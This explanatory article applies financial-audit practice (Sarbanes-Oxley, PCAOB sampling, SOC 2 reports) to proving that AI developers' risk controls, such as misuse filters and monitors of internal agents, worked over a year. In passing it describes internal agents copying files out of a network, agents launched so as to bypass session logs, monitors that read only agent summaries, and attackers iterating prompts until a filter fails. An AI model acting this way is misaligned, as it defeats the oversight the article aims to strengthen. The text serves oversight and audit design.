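# How AI developers show that their risk controls worked over a period

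## What it means to show that a control worked over a period

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on severe risks, called safety frameworks. A safety framework sets capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and lists the risk controls that the developer promises to apply once a model crosses them. A risk control is any technical or organisational measure the developer relies on to prevent, detect or correct a harmful event. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, software that monitors what AI agents do inside the company, and the approval that a model needs before release.

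A developer can test a control on one day and publish the result, but showing that the control kept working through the next quarter or year takes other evidence. Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem, because investors who rely on a company's accounts also rely on the procedures that produced them. In the United States, listed companies must report on those procedures every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor also tests them. The rules for this reporting and testing draw distinctions that claims about AI risk controls need too, and a single example illustrates most of them.

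### Three claims about one monitor

Suppose a developer announces that a monitor checks every session of its internal agents. Internal agents are AI systems that the developer's own staff assign to work on code, experiments or infrastructure, often for hours with little supervision. The monitor is a second AI model that reads the log of each session and alerts a staff member when it finds something suspicious, such as an agent trying to copy files out of the company's network.

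At a minimum, the announcement means that the monitor exists. The source code, a page in the staff handbook, or one demonstration to a visitor would be enough to show that, but none of these is evidence that the monitor catches anything.

On a stronger reading, showing that the monitor worked means showing that it would do its job if everything ran as described. Auditors call this design effectiveness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US listed companies. Under its *AS 2201* (2007), an auditor asks whether a control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. A badly designed monitor can run exactly as prescribed and still fail. If it reads only the summary that an agent writes at the end of a session, not the commands the agent ran, it will miss any theft that the agent leaves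 out of the summary. To test the design, the developer can follow one session from launch to alert, which auditors call a walkthrough, or plant sessions in which an agent does something forbidden and check whether the monitor raises an alert.

Most readers would take the announcement to mean also that the monitor checked every session, all year. This is a claim of operating effectiveness, meaning that the control, as people or systems actually ran it, worked as designed each time the company needed it. The evidence has to start from a complete list of sessions drawn from a source other than the monitor, since a monitor cannot log a session that never reached it. Someone must match that list against the monitor's records and find out whether the alerts reached a person who understood them and had the power to stop the agent, including in the weeks when half the team was on holiday. Each session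 without a match, and each alert that nobody opened, is a deviation, the auditor's word for a case where a control did not operate as designed.

A test of controls is any procedure that checks whether a control operated. The PCAOB ranks four types by the strength of evidence they ordinarily give, from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. For the monitor, inquiry means asking the team that runs it, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control works. Observation means watching the monitor run, which gives evidence only about the time it was watched. Inspection means reading the logs and alert tickets, and re-performance means running the check again on stored sessions and comparing results. Only inspection and re-performance can check how the monitor worked in the past, and both depend on records kept from that time.

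A year without alerts is poor evidence that a monitor worked, because it could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor broke in March. Similarly, in accounting, the PCAOB does not allow auditors to infer that a control is effective because they found no errors in the accounts. They must test the control directly, though the absence of errors may inform their view of how much testing it needs.

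By saying "every," the developer also claims more than an auditor would. Internal control gives reasonable assurance, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. A monitor that missed a few sessions out of a hundred thousand might therefore pass an auditor's test, even though the developer's announcement would be literally false.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and internal control

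Internal control over financial reporting is the accounting term for the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. Examples include requiring a second signature on large payments and comparing the ledger with the bank statement each month. These controls became a matter of public reporting after a series of corporate and accounting scandals. Accountants in Miami's *Sarbanes-Oxley 404 Requires Public Company Assessment of Controls* lists Enron, Tyco International and Adelphia among them. Congress responded to the scandals with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, whose stated purpose is to protect investors by making corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable.

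Four provisions of *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the Act as Congress passed it, matter here. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They must also state that they are responsible for the internal controls. As enacted, the section requires them to evaluate the controls as of a date within 90 days before the report, publish their conclusions, and indicate whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation. They must also tell the auditors and the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, about any fraud, however small, by an employee with a significant role in the controls.

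Section 404(a) also requires the annual report to contain management's own assessment of whether internal control over financial reporting was effective as of the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company to "attest to, and report on" that assessment. Congress later exempted two groups from the auditor requirement (amended text in the U.S. Code, *Management assessment of internal controls*, 2002). These are emerging growth companies, a class of more recently listed firms, and companies too small for regulators to class them as accelerated filers. Their management must still make the assessment.

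Section 906 requires the same two officers to attach a written statement to each report that contains financial statements, certifying that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. For wilful false certification, the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years. Because the statement does not mention controls, these penalties apply to misrepresenting the company's finances, while the claim that the controls worked falls under sections 302 and 404.

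Management makes an assertion that its controls were effective, measured against named criteria. The auditor gives an attestation, which is an independent examiner's report. Congress wrote section 404(b) as a report on management's assessment, but the PCAOB has the auditor give an opinion on the controls themselves, using the same criteria as management. Management must confirm in writing that it did not use the auditor's work to reach its own conclusion, so that one set of tests cannot support both. If the auditor finds a fault serious enough to make the controls ineffective, the auditor must give an adverse opinion and describe the fault, even if management left it out of its assertion. If management restricts what the auditor may examine, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

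The two sides may also gather different kinds of evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, lets managers rely on ongoing monitoring and self-assessment where risk is low, according to its *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007). In a small company, managers' daily contact with a control may be enough. The SEC says that staff who assess a control they operate generally supply weaker evidence because they are less objective, and it expects more direct testing by independent people as risk rises.

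For the monitor, management's assertion would be a statement signed by an executive, such as "our monitoring of internal agents was effective, judged against the following criteria". An attestation would be an outsider's own conclusion about whether the monitoring was effective, based on the outsider's own tests. Some people now propose a Sarbanes-Oxley regime of this sort for AI developers. The announcement in the example is neither an assertion nor an attestation, because nobody has signed it and it names no criteria.

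### A date or a period

The announcement also says nothing about time. The financial model is easy to misread on this point, because auditors usually spend months testing controls before giving an opinion under section 404, but the opinion concerns one day. The PCAOB's specimen report states that the company maintained effective internal control "as of December 31, 20X8".

Auditors test controls over a period because evidence from a single day would be weak. The PCAOB asks for evidence that the controls operated effectively for a sufficient period, which may be shorter than the financial year. It tells auditors to balance testing over a longer period against testing close to the final date. An auditor who tests in September must decide what further evidence is needed for the remaining months, and if the risk of change is low, questioning staff may be enough. The SEC similarly expects management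 to consider evidence from a reasonable part of the year, including its last day.

Two further rules show how much an opinion about controls on a single date can differ from a claim about the whole year. If a company replaces a control during the year and the new one has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the PCAOB does not require the auditor to test the old one for this opinion. If management finds a serious weakness but repairs it before the year ends, the SEC allows management to conclude that its controls are effective.

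Suppose the developer's monitor stopped reading logs on 1 March, engineers repaired it on 1 June, and an examiner tested it from September to December. The examiner could correctly conclude that the monitor was effective as of 31 December, even though it had checked no sessions for 92 days, a quarter of the year.

Accounting has several ways to limit the damage. Officers report their conclusions under section 302 every quarter. SEC rules also require a company to disclose any change during a quarter that materially affected its internal control, according to an SEC text reprinted in GlobalSpec's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. The 2007 guidance tells management to consider disclosing weaknesses it has repaired. The most important protection is that the auditor also examines the accounts themselves. The PCAOB requires direct checks on every relevant part of the financial statements, however good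 the controls look. An auditor who wants to do fewer of these checks because the controls are strong needs evidence that the controls worked during the entire period of reliance. If a control failed in spring, the auditor can therefore still examine spring's transactions directly.

An AI developer has no annual accounts to examine in that way. If it kept the logs from March to May, it can run the repaired monitor over them and may learn what the agents did. But an agent that copied files out of the network would have finished long before then. When a control is meant to stop harm as it happens, few people outside the company would be interested in an opinion on whether it was working on 31 December.

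Another kind of accountant's report, the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, is a closer parallel. Companies that process data or run software for others often commission one. On behalf of the company's customers, a certified public accountant examines its controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains a description of the system, an assertion by management and the accountant's opinion, as well as the tests and their results if the engagement covers how the controls operated.

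SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, according to Kahn Litwin's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls as of a specific date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a specified period. That period is commonly 12 months but can run from six to 18, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* by the accounting firm Wolf & Company. In its assertion, management must also state whether its description fairly presents the system as it stood "throughout the specified period", according to the list of components in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022).

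The same distinction applies when auditors of listed companies use reports on outside firms that handle part of a client's bookkeeping. In the PCAOB's view, a report that doesn't test the controls in operation gives no evidence that they operated effectively, however well it describes them. The auditor must do more work if a significant time has passed between the end of the tested period and the date that matters to the client.

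| Statement | Who makes it | Subject | Time it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 certification | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report, the accounts and the effectiveness of internal controls | For the controls, a date within 90 days before each report (as enacted) |
| Section 404(a) assessment | Management | Internal control over financial reporting | Last day of the financial year |
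| Section 404(b) opinion | Outside auditor | Internal control over financial reporting | Last day of the financial year |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Certified public accountant | Design of a service company's controls | A date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Certified public accountant | Design and operation of those controls | A period, commonly 12 months |

A Type 2 examination of the monitor for the calendar year would have to address the spring failure, because the period includes March to May. But management writes the description of the system, and if that description leaves out one research team's agents, the accountant's opinion won't cover them either. The opinion also doesn't cover anything after the period ends. Auditors of listed companies must warn readers that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, and that warning applies at least as much to a monitor whose agents get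 new tools in January.

### Three grades of deficiency

US auditors sort the faults they find in controls into three grades. The PCAOB defines a deficiency as a fault in design or operation that leaves staff unable, in their normal work, to "prevent or detect misstatements on a timely basis". A significant deficiency is "less severe than a material weakness, yet important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness exists where "there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement" of the accounts will not be prevented or detected in time.

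Who learns of a control fault depends on how severely it is graded. Under the SEC's rules, management must publicly disclose any material weakness that remains at year-end, and it cannot conclude that internal control is effective if there is even one. Management reports significant deficiencies to the audit committee and the outside auditor, and investors may never learn of them. The grade depends on what could have happened, so a company cannot excuse a fault by showing that no error resulted. It may cite a compensating control, one that limits the harm when the first control fails, if that control is precise enough to catch a material error.

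By these definitions, a design fault and an operating fault can be equally serious. A monitor that reads only summaries is deficient in design every day of the year, while the monitor that went offline in spring was deficient in operation for 92 days. To grade either fault, an examiner would have to know what counts as material for an AI developer.

### The controls AI developers rely on

Monitoring internal agents is one of perhaps nine kinds of risk control in common use. These kinds overlap, and each can become less effective without anyone noticing.

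| Risk control | One way it could stop working unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Misuse filters, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content | Engineers launch a new product and never connect the filter to it |
| Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests | An update weakens refusals in a language that nobody retests |
| Access limits, which reserve risky capabilities for vetted customers | A vetted customer shares its login, or an approval outlives the reason for it |
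| Account enforcement, which finds and bans abusive users | Banned users come back under new names, and the count of bans still looks healthy |
| Monitoring of internal agents | One team starts its agents through a script that bypasses the session log |
| Containment, which keeps agents inside a closed computing environment | A change to network settings opens a route out, and for months no agent takes it |
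| Protection of model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Staff who move to other teams keep their access rights |
| Capability tests and release gates, which hold a model back until it passes review | The team tests one version and ships a later one |
| Incident response, which stops and repairs harm under way | The emergency contact list goes out of date, and no emergency exposes it |

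Most of these failures leave the control's own records looking normal. The misuse filter logs no errors for a product whose traffic never reaches it. The release gate has a signed approval on file, but for the wrong version. An examiner can't find such gaps from the control's records alone and needs a second record to compare them with, such as a list of products, sessions, shipped versions or current staff.

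### Where the accounting model stops fitting

An auditor looking for gaps in a finance department's controls has agreed criteria, a monetary threshold for what matters, and systems that often stay the same between tests. An examiner of AI risk controls can't count on any of these.

Criteria must come first because "effective" has no fixed meaning without them. SEC rules require management to judge its controls against a recognised framework from a body that followed due process, including wide circulation for public comment. The usual example is *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, published in 1992 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). The COSO framework is fairly loose. It names five components of internal control, including risk assessment and monitoring, and the SEC notes that whether they are present and functioning is a subjective judgement.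 The underlying accounting principles are firmer, because they determine what counts as a misstatement.

AI developers have no settled equivalent at either level. Each writes and interprets its own safety framework, and can amend it during the year. General standards for managing AI risk exist, such as ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation runs its management system and does not specify what share of attacks a misuse filter must stop. Two developers could therefore both declare their filters effective in good faith and mean quite different things.

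Materiality is the accountant's term for the size at which an error matters to people who use the accounts. The PCAOB tells auditors to use the same materiality considerations for controls as for the annual financial statements. This takes judgement, and the SEC wants qualitative factors considered alongside quantities. Still, auditors can measure errors in money and often set an upper limit on them, since a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount it recorded. If an auditor takes $5 million as material and the payments that went through a faulty approval step total $200,000, overpayment through that step cannot reach the threshold on its own.

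That kind of arithmetic does not work for the monitor. Suppose it missed 400 of 100,000 sessions, or 0.4 per cent. If the 400 were agents reformatting documents, the lapse hardly matters. If one of them had access to the model's weights, that session could matter more than all the others together, and no recorded amount limits the possible loss. The examiner must know what each missed agent could do, which the percentage does not show. An auditor cannot ignore a few large transactions either, but can see from the ledger which ones are large.

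Change within the period is the hardest of the three to accommodate. Fully automated controls are easier because they do not fail through fatigue or carelessness. Under what the PCAOB calls benchmarking, an auditor who tested such a control in an earlier year may conclude that it still works without repeating the test, provided the program is unchanged and the company's controls over program changes and access are effective. Even then, the PCAOB warns that changes in the data a control relies on can affect it. A program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates, and a control designed for a file that holds only positive amounts stops working once someone begins to post negative ones.

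The monitor may not qualify even though it is automated, because a developer may swap the model inside it, reword its instructions or raise its alert threshold, and the agents it watches also change. A new generation of agents with new tools affects the monitor as negative amounts affect the file check, even if nobody has changed the monitor's code. A developer that replaces its monitor every six weeks runs eight or nine versions in a year. An opinion as of 31 December could rest on the last version, but a claim about the year needs evidence on each, and some will have run too briefly to produce much.

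In financial auditing, the PCAOB warns that collusion or management override can defeat internal control, and it tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. Attacks on a misuse filter can change much faster. Someone can send hundreds of variations of a request in an afternoon and post the one that works for others to copy. The filter's code is then the same as when it was tested, and it still operates as designed, but it no longer stops the attack. In an auditor's terms, the control now has a deficiency in design, although nobody at the company changed anything, and a log showing that the filter ran without fault would not reveal it.

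## Sampled records and re-performance

Among an AI developer's controls, human review of a monitor's alerts is the most like those auditors routinely test. A reviewer checks each alert, records a decision and passes on anything serious, much as a clerk approves invoices. To find out whether clerks did this properly all year, an auditor inspects the approval records for a sample of invoices and sometimes repeats the checks. An examiner can test alert reviews in the same way.

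Suppose a monitor of internal agents raised 12,000 alerts in a calendar year. The developer's procedure requires a trained reviewer to open each alert within 24 hours, read the log of the agent's session and record a verdict with a reason. If the session looks dangerous, the reviewer must call an engineer who can stop the agent.

### Setting up the test

The examiner first defines the population, the complete set of items that the conclusion will cover. Here it is every alert raised between 1 January and 31 December. The examiner draws the sample from the monitor's raw output and then looks for the matching tickets. Sampling from the ticketing system, where reviewers record their verdicts, would be easier but would miss any alert that never became a ticket. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, describes the same problem in accounts. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales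 has to start from shipping documents, because a sample of recorded sales cannot contain an unrecorded one.

The examiner also has to decide what counts as a deviation before looking at any records. An alert opened late, an untrained reviewer, a missing reason and a failure to call the engineer are easy to define, but a wrong verdict is harder. If only missed steps count, a reviewer who marks every alert harmless, on time and with a plausible reason, has no deviations. Counting wrong verdicts as well requires a qualified person to read the session logs again.

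Inspection is enough to find missed steps. The examiner compares the time of each alert with the time someone opened it, and checks the reviewer's name against the training records. If the logs are complete, software can do this for all 12,000 of the year's alerts. Re-performance checks the verdicts themselves. A second reviewer, who has not seen the first verdict, reads the same log and reaches a verdict independently. At 20 minutes an alert, doing this for the whole year would take 4,000 hours, or about two people working full time, but sampling reduces that to a manageable amount.

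Before drawing the sample, the auditor also sets what the PCAOB calls the tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviation the auditor would accept without relying less on the control. An auditor who wants strong assurance from the sample alone might set it at 5 per cent or lower, and one who has other evidence might accept 10 per cent or more. Auditors can accept these rates because a missing approval doesn't make a payment wrong, and because they also check the accounts themselves. The first reason also applies to alerts, since most unread alerts will be false alarms, but the second mostly doesn't, because checking the logs later cannot retrieve files that an agent has already copied out.

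### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the examiner picks 60 alerts at random from the whole year, re-performs the review of each, and finds no deviation. The deviation rate across all 12,000 alerts could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If the true deviation rate is p, the chance that one randomly chosen alert is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The examiner looks for the rate at which a clean sample would be so unlikely that higher rates can be ruled out. At a confidence level c, that is the rate at which the chance falls to 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and solving for p gives the upper limit:

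p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If a random sample of 60 items contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 per cent. At any higher rate, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no failures.

| Clean items | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Deviations possible among 12,000 alerts (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
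| 22 | 9.9% | 12.7% | about 1,530 |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% | about 1,360 |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% | about 580 |
| 300 | 0.76% | 0.99% | about 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.08% | 0.10% | about 12 |

When every item in a sample is clean, dividing three by the number of items gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence. To show that fewer than one review in 1,000 went wrong, the examiner needs about 3,000 clean ones. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Sixty clean alerts support the same limit, about 5 per cent, whether the monitor raised 12,000 alerts in the year or 12 million, but a thousand times as many bad reviews could go undetected in the second case.

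The PCAOB gives an example with these proportions. If the tolerable rate is 5 per cent and an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. In practice, samples are often smaller. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms. The firms typically planned for no deviations, and the inputs they reported imply samples of 22 to 59 items. The smallest assumes a tolerable rate of 10 per cent and 90 per cent confidence. A sample of 22 alerts with no deviations would still be consistent with more than a thousand bad reviews.

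The formula also assumes random selection. Five of the six firms allowed what auditors call haphazard selection, picking items without a system while trying not to favour any. Auditing standards permit this, but Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors may struggle to pick unbiased samples by hand. An examiner who picks 60 tickets from a list this way cannot rely on the 4.9 per cent figure.

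### Lapses that a random sample can miss

Deviations often come in clusters. Suppose the review team was short-staffed in August and closed 300 of that month's 1,000 alerts unread. Those 300 are 2.5 per cent of the year's alerts, and a random sample of 60 from the whole year would miss all of them 22 per cent of the time. Taking five random alerts from each month barely helps, since the five from August would all be clean 17 per cent of the time. Taking 25 from August alone would almost certainly find the problem. To support a claim that the control worked throughout the year, the examiner therefore needs enough items from each month, or from each shift or office where the work might have gone differently.

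Alerts about real harm are likely to be even rarer. If 12 of the 12,000 alerts concerned an agent that was doing something harmful, a sample of 60 would have a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sixty correct verdicts on false alarms give little evidence about how reviewers handle real harm. Auditors have a partial solution for large transactions. When they test account balances directly, all six firms in the survey require or encourage them to examine every item larger than the error they could tolerate and sample only the rest. An examiner of alerts could, for instance, re-read every alert about an agent with access to model weights and sample the others. Planting harmful sessions for the reviewers to find would also help.

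### Judging deviations and missing records

Suppose instead that 57 of the 60 reviews are clean, one reviewer opened an alert six hours late, and the developer has deleted the session logs for the other two alerts, so the examiner cannot re-perform those reviews. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider why they could not examine an item and ordinarily to count it as a deviation. That makes three deviations, or 5 per cent of the sample, and raises the upper limit on the deviation rate at 95 per cent confidence to 12.4 per cent, or about 1,500 alerts. Deleting logs early for privacy reasons therefore weakens a developer's evidence that its control worked.

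Showing that a control worked takes much more evidence than showing that it failed. The deviation rate in a sample can be too high even when it is below the tolerable rate. Two deviations in a sample of 60 is a rate of 3.3 per cent, but the upper limit on the true rate is 10.1 per cent, and the PCAOB says an auditor may find the risk of a true rate above 5 per cent unacceptable. One deviation gives an upper limit of 7.7 per cent.

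The cause of a deviation matters as well as the number of deviations. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether a deviation came from carelessness, misunderstanding or deliberate conduct, and a deliberate one ordinarily calls for a broader look. An alert opened six hours late suggests a staffing problem, but a reviewer who closed alerts about agents run by his own team raises doubts about every verdict he recorded, whatever the deviation rate in the sample.

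Two of the firms told Christensen and colleagues that an auditor who finds a deviation can double the sample and accept the control if no more turn up. Another said that it usually does not enlarge the sample, because it expects to find more deviations. Doubling the sample makes a weak control more likely to pass. A control that fails one time in ten has a 9.8 per cent chance of passing a test that allows no deviations in 22 items. If an auditor who finds one deviation tests another 22 items and accepts the control when those are clean, the chance rises to 12 per cent. The increase is small, but a developer allowed to extend the sample as often as it liked could eventually pass with a poor control.

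### Carrying a September test to December

Auditors rarely do all their testing after the year ends. If an examiner tests alerts in September, a random sample from January to September gives no statistical support for October to December. Auditors call the additional work to cover those months roll-forward. According to the PCAOB, the amount needed depends on the control and its risks, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the remaining period and the possibility of significant changes.

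If an examiner samples 15 alerts from the last quarter and finds no failures in how they were reviewed, the upper limit on the failure rate for that quarter is 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Keeping the limit under 5 per cent takes at least 59 alerts from that quarter alone, again with no failures. Asking staff whether anything changed would be a poor substitute for this sampling at a developer that gave its agents new tools in November and doubled the number of alerts.

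### Why auditors test a program once

Auditors use sampling mainly for controls that people carry out. The firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed use it less often for automated controls, with good reason. Suppose a payment system blocks any payment above $10,000 that lacks a second approval. An auditor enters an unapproved payment of $10,001 and sees the system reject it, then enters one for $9,999 and sees it go through. Since the program applies the same rule to every payment, testing another 60 would add almost no evidence.

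An auditor who tests a program in September also needs to know whether the same program was running in March. Auditors check this by testing general controls, which govern who can change the code, who can gain access to it and how the company runs its computers. If these controls hold, one test of the program can stand for the whole year. Benchmarking extends this reasoning from one year to the next. The PCAOB considers a control better suited to benchmarking if an auditor can match the control to a defined program, the program seldom changes, and a reliable report shows when programmers last compiled the running version. Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software that the customer cannot modify.

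Much of a misuse filter would meet this criterion. The code that sends each request to the filter, and blocks the answer when the filter flags the request, follows fixed rules. An examiner could test it once for each product and then rely on controls over changes to it. But the part that decides whether a request is dangerous is usually a classifier, a model that has learned from examples to sort inputs into categories, and no one wrote down the rule it applies.

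The PCAOB's passages on benchmarking do not discuss learned classifiers, but the reasoning behind a single test fails for them in three places. The first is the input. The payment rule has two outcomes with a known boundary between them, so two tests cover it. A classifier that the developer never changes may still block a question about nerve agents in English and let the same question through in Welsh, or in English with every third letter replaced. An examiner can only measure an error rate, and that rate holds for the mix of requests in the sample. If one request in 100,000 of ordinary traffic is dangerous, then 3,000 correct answers on a sample of that traffic are almost all answers to harmless questions.

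Identifying which version of a classifier was running is also difficult, because much of what determines its verdicts is outside its code. If an engineer raises the blocking score, above which the classifier stops a request, from 0.5 to 0.7, more requests get through, but a report of compilation dates would not show the change.

Attackers cause the third failure by looking for errors instead of meeting them by chance. Suppose that a filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests and that each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and someone who makes 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer, but developers can ban accounts that keep trying. An examiner therefore cannot tell from the error rate on a fixed set of requests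 how often determined users succeeded.

### Sampling each version and each change

A learned classifier therefore needs evidence closer to what auditors gather on human judgement. Because the classifier changes quickly, the examiner can also treat each version as a separate population. A new version begins whenever the developer changes the weights, the instructions or the blocking score.

Pooling versions hides differences between them. Suppose a developer ran nine versions of its monitor in a year and the examiner re-performed 60 randomly chosen decisions from each, 540 in all, without finding an error. If each version handled an equal share of the traffic, the upper limit on the error rate for the whole year would be about 0.55 per cent. For any single version it would still be 4.9 per cent, because only 60 of the decisions came from that version. To show an error rate below one in 1,000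 for each of the nine, the examiner would have to re-perform about 27,000 decisions without finding an error. A version that ran for three days during an emergency may not have made enough decisions to sample, in which case the examiner would have to check them all.

The samples must also include sessions or requests that the classifier let through, because its most serious errors are among them. Most of what it let through is harmless, so the examiner can draw more heavily from items that scored just below the blocking threshold or came from accounts the developer later banned. This is valid as long as every item has a known chance of selection, so that the examiner can weight the results to represent the whole population. The experts who label the items will disagree on some, so the definition of a deviation should include an agreed rule for close cases.

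Re-performing an old decision also requires the developer to have kept the exact model version, its settings and the input. Even then, some models give slightly different answers to the same input. The examiner therefore needs to decide beforehand how much variation is acceptable, and to treat a changed verdict near the threshold differently from one that moves from "clearly dangerous" to "harmless".

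The second body of evidence concerns the change process itself. Its population is every change that reached users or internal agents in the year, taken from the system that deploys software and not from the list of approved requests, which would omit an unapproved change. For each one, the examiner asks:

- Did the developer test this exact version before it went live?
- Did someone with the authority to stop the release see the results?
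- Did the version and settings that went live match the ones tested?
- If engineers skipped a step in an emergency, did they complete it afterwards?

A developer with 40 such changes in a year can have all of them examined, which removes sampling uncertainty. The risk of using the wrong test or misreading the records remains. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and examining more items does not reduce it.

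Evidence on changes shows that each version passed the developer's tests before release, but not whether those tests resembled what attackers tried weeks later. To check that, the examiner would need new attacks at intervals through the year. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, relies on this kind of repeated testing.

| Part of the control | Suitable evidence for a full year |
|---|---|
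| Code that sends each request or session to the classifier | One test per product, plus tests of controls over changes |
| Classifier's decisions | Random samples from each version, including items it let through |
| Changes to weights, instructions or thresholds | Every change, or a sample if there are too many |
| Human review of alerts | Re-performed sample from each month, plus all of the most serious alerts |
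| Resistance to new attacks | Fresh tests at intervals |

### What SOC 2 reports cover at AI developers

Large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already offer their business customers SOC 2 Type 2 reports, the closest commonly used equivalent of the evidence described above. Outsiders usually can't read these reports. Only specified parties with enough knowledge of the company's system may use a SOC 2 report, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

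These reports cover the protection of customers' data and the reliability of the service. At an AI developer, such a report could give good evidence on whether the company removed departing employees' access, approved changes to its production systems and followed its procedure after a security incident. Some of these controls also matter for severe risks, since a thief with a former employee's login could steal model weights as well as customer records. However, the accountant's tests are relevant to the weights only if management's description of the system includes the machines that store them.

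The SOC 2 criteria do not require a filter to stop a given share of requests for help with a biological weapon, so a developer can receive a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report even if anyone can bypass its misuse filter. The criteria also do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Monitoring of internal agents may fall outside the examination, since those agents work on the developer's own research and not for a customer.

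The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) has proposed adding AI to its SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (inputs that make a model ignore its instructions), data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and risks from automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. An engagement that began on that date and covered the next twelve months would produce a report in early 2029.

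The draft would be an improvement because it would give accountants a reason to ask about monitoring and manipulation. But points of focus in the current criteria help an accountant judge whether a company meets a criterion, and companies don't have to satisfy each one. The new points, as Umesh describes them, list subjects for controls and don't set a detection rate.

COSO, whose framework most US companies use to judge their financial controls, released guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the five components and 17 principles of its 2013 framework to eight types of use. It includes minimum control expectations and a starting set of metrics for each company to build on. Two of the types, monitoring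 and continuous review by AI and the autonomous execution of tasks, apply when a developer uses one model to monitor the work of others.

This gives an examiner a more specific starting point than the 2013 framework, which does not mention generative AI, but it does not add official criteria. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which go through a formal issuing process, from guidance on applying them, and the roadmap is guidance. It is also written for organisations that use generative AI in their own processes, which describes a developer's monitor better than the developer's defences against strangers seeking help with a weapon.

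### Reports that all look the same

New criteria would help little if accountants tested every company in the same way. Software vendors now sell tools that automatically collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise results in weeks or hours. Some vendors refer customers to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a source can be identical except for the client's logo. The same article warns that rushed reports may rely too heavily on inquiry, which the PCAOB ranks as the weakest form of evidence.

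The accountants making these complaints mostly work for firms that compete with the high-volume sellers, and the article does not estimate how many reports are poor. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. For AI developers, automatic collection could improve the evidence. A direct connection to the deployment system can supply the full list of changes, while a client choosing its own screenshots might leave some out.

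The AICPA has nevertheless changed how it checks its members' work. In peer review, one accounting firm examines the quality of another's engagements. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers to SOC 2 work with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Work that does not respond to the particular client's risks is "nonconforming", meaning it falls short of professional standards. Because one file may look adequate on its own, reviewers who see warning signs may select several, often about five from different partners, and compare them.

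A standard sample of 25 items for every control at every client is the sort of pattern to look for in an accounting firm's testing. At an AI developer, the firm might test 25 items each for an office door log, a password policy and a classifier that changed nine times during the year. The AICPA suggests that companies ask an accounting firm about its sampling before they hire it. A customer relying on the report could ask the developer which classifier versions the 25 items came from.

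## Records that controls leave as they run

A log of every decision a classifier makes, with the version that made it, would be enough to answer that customer's question for the whole year. Software can compare the log with a separate list of requests or sessions and count the ones the classifier skipped, so an examiner doesn't have to estimate from a sample how often the control failed to run.

To check whether the control's decisions were right, the examiner still has to re-perform a sample of them.

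### Coverage

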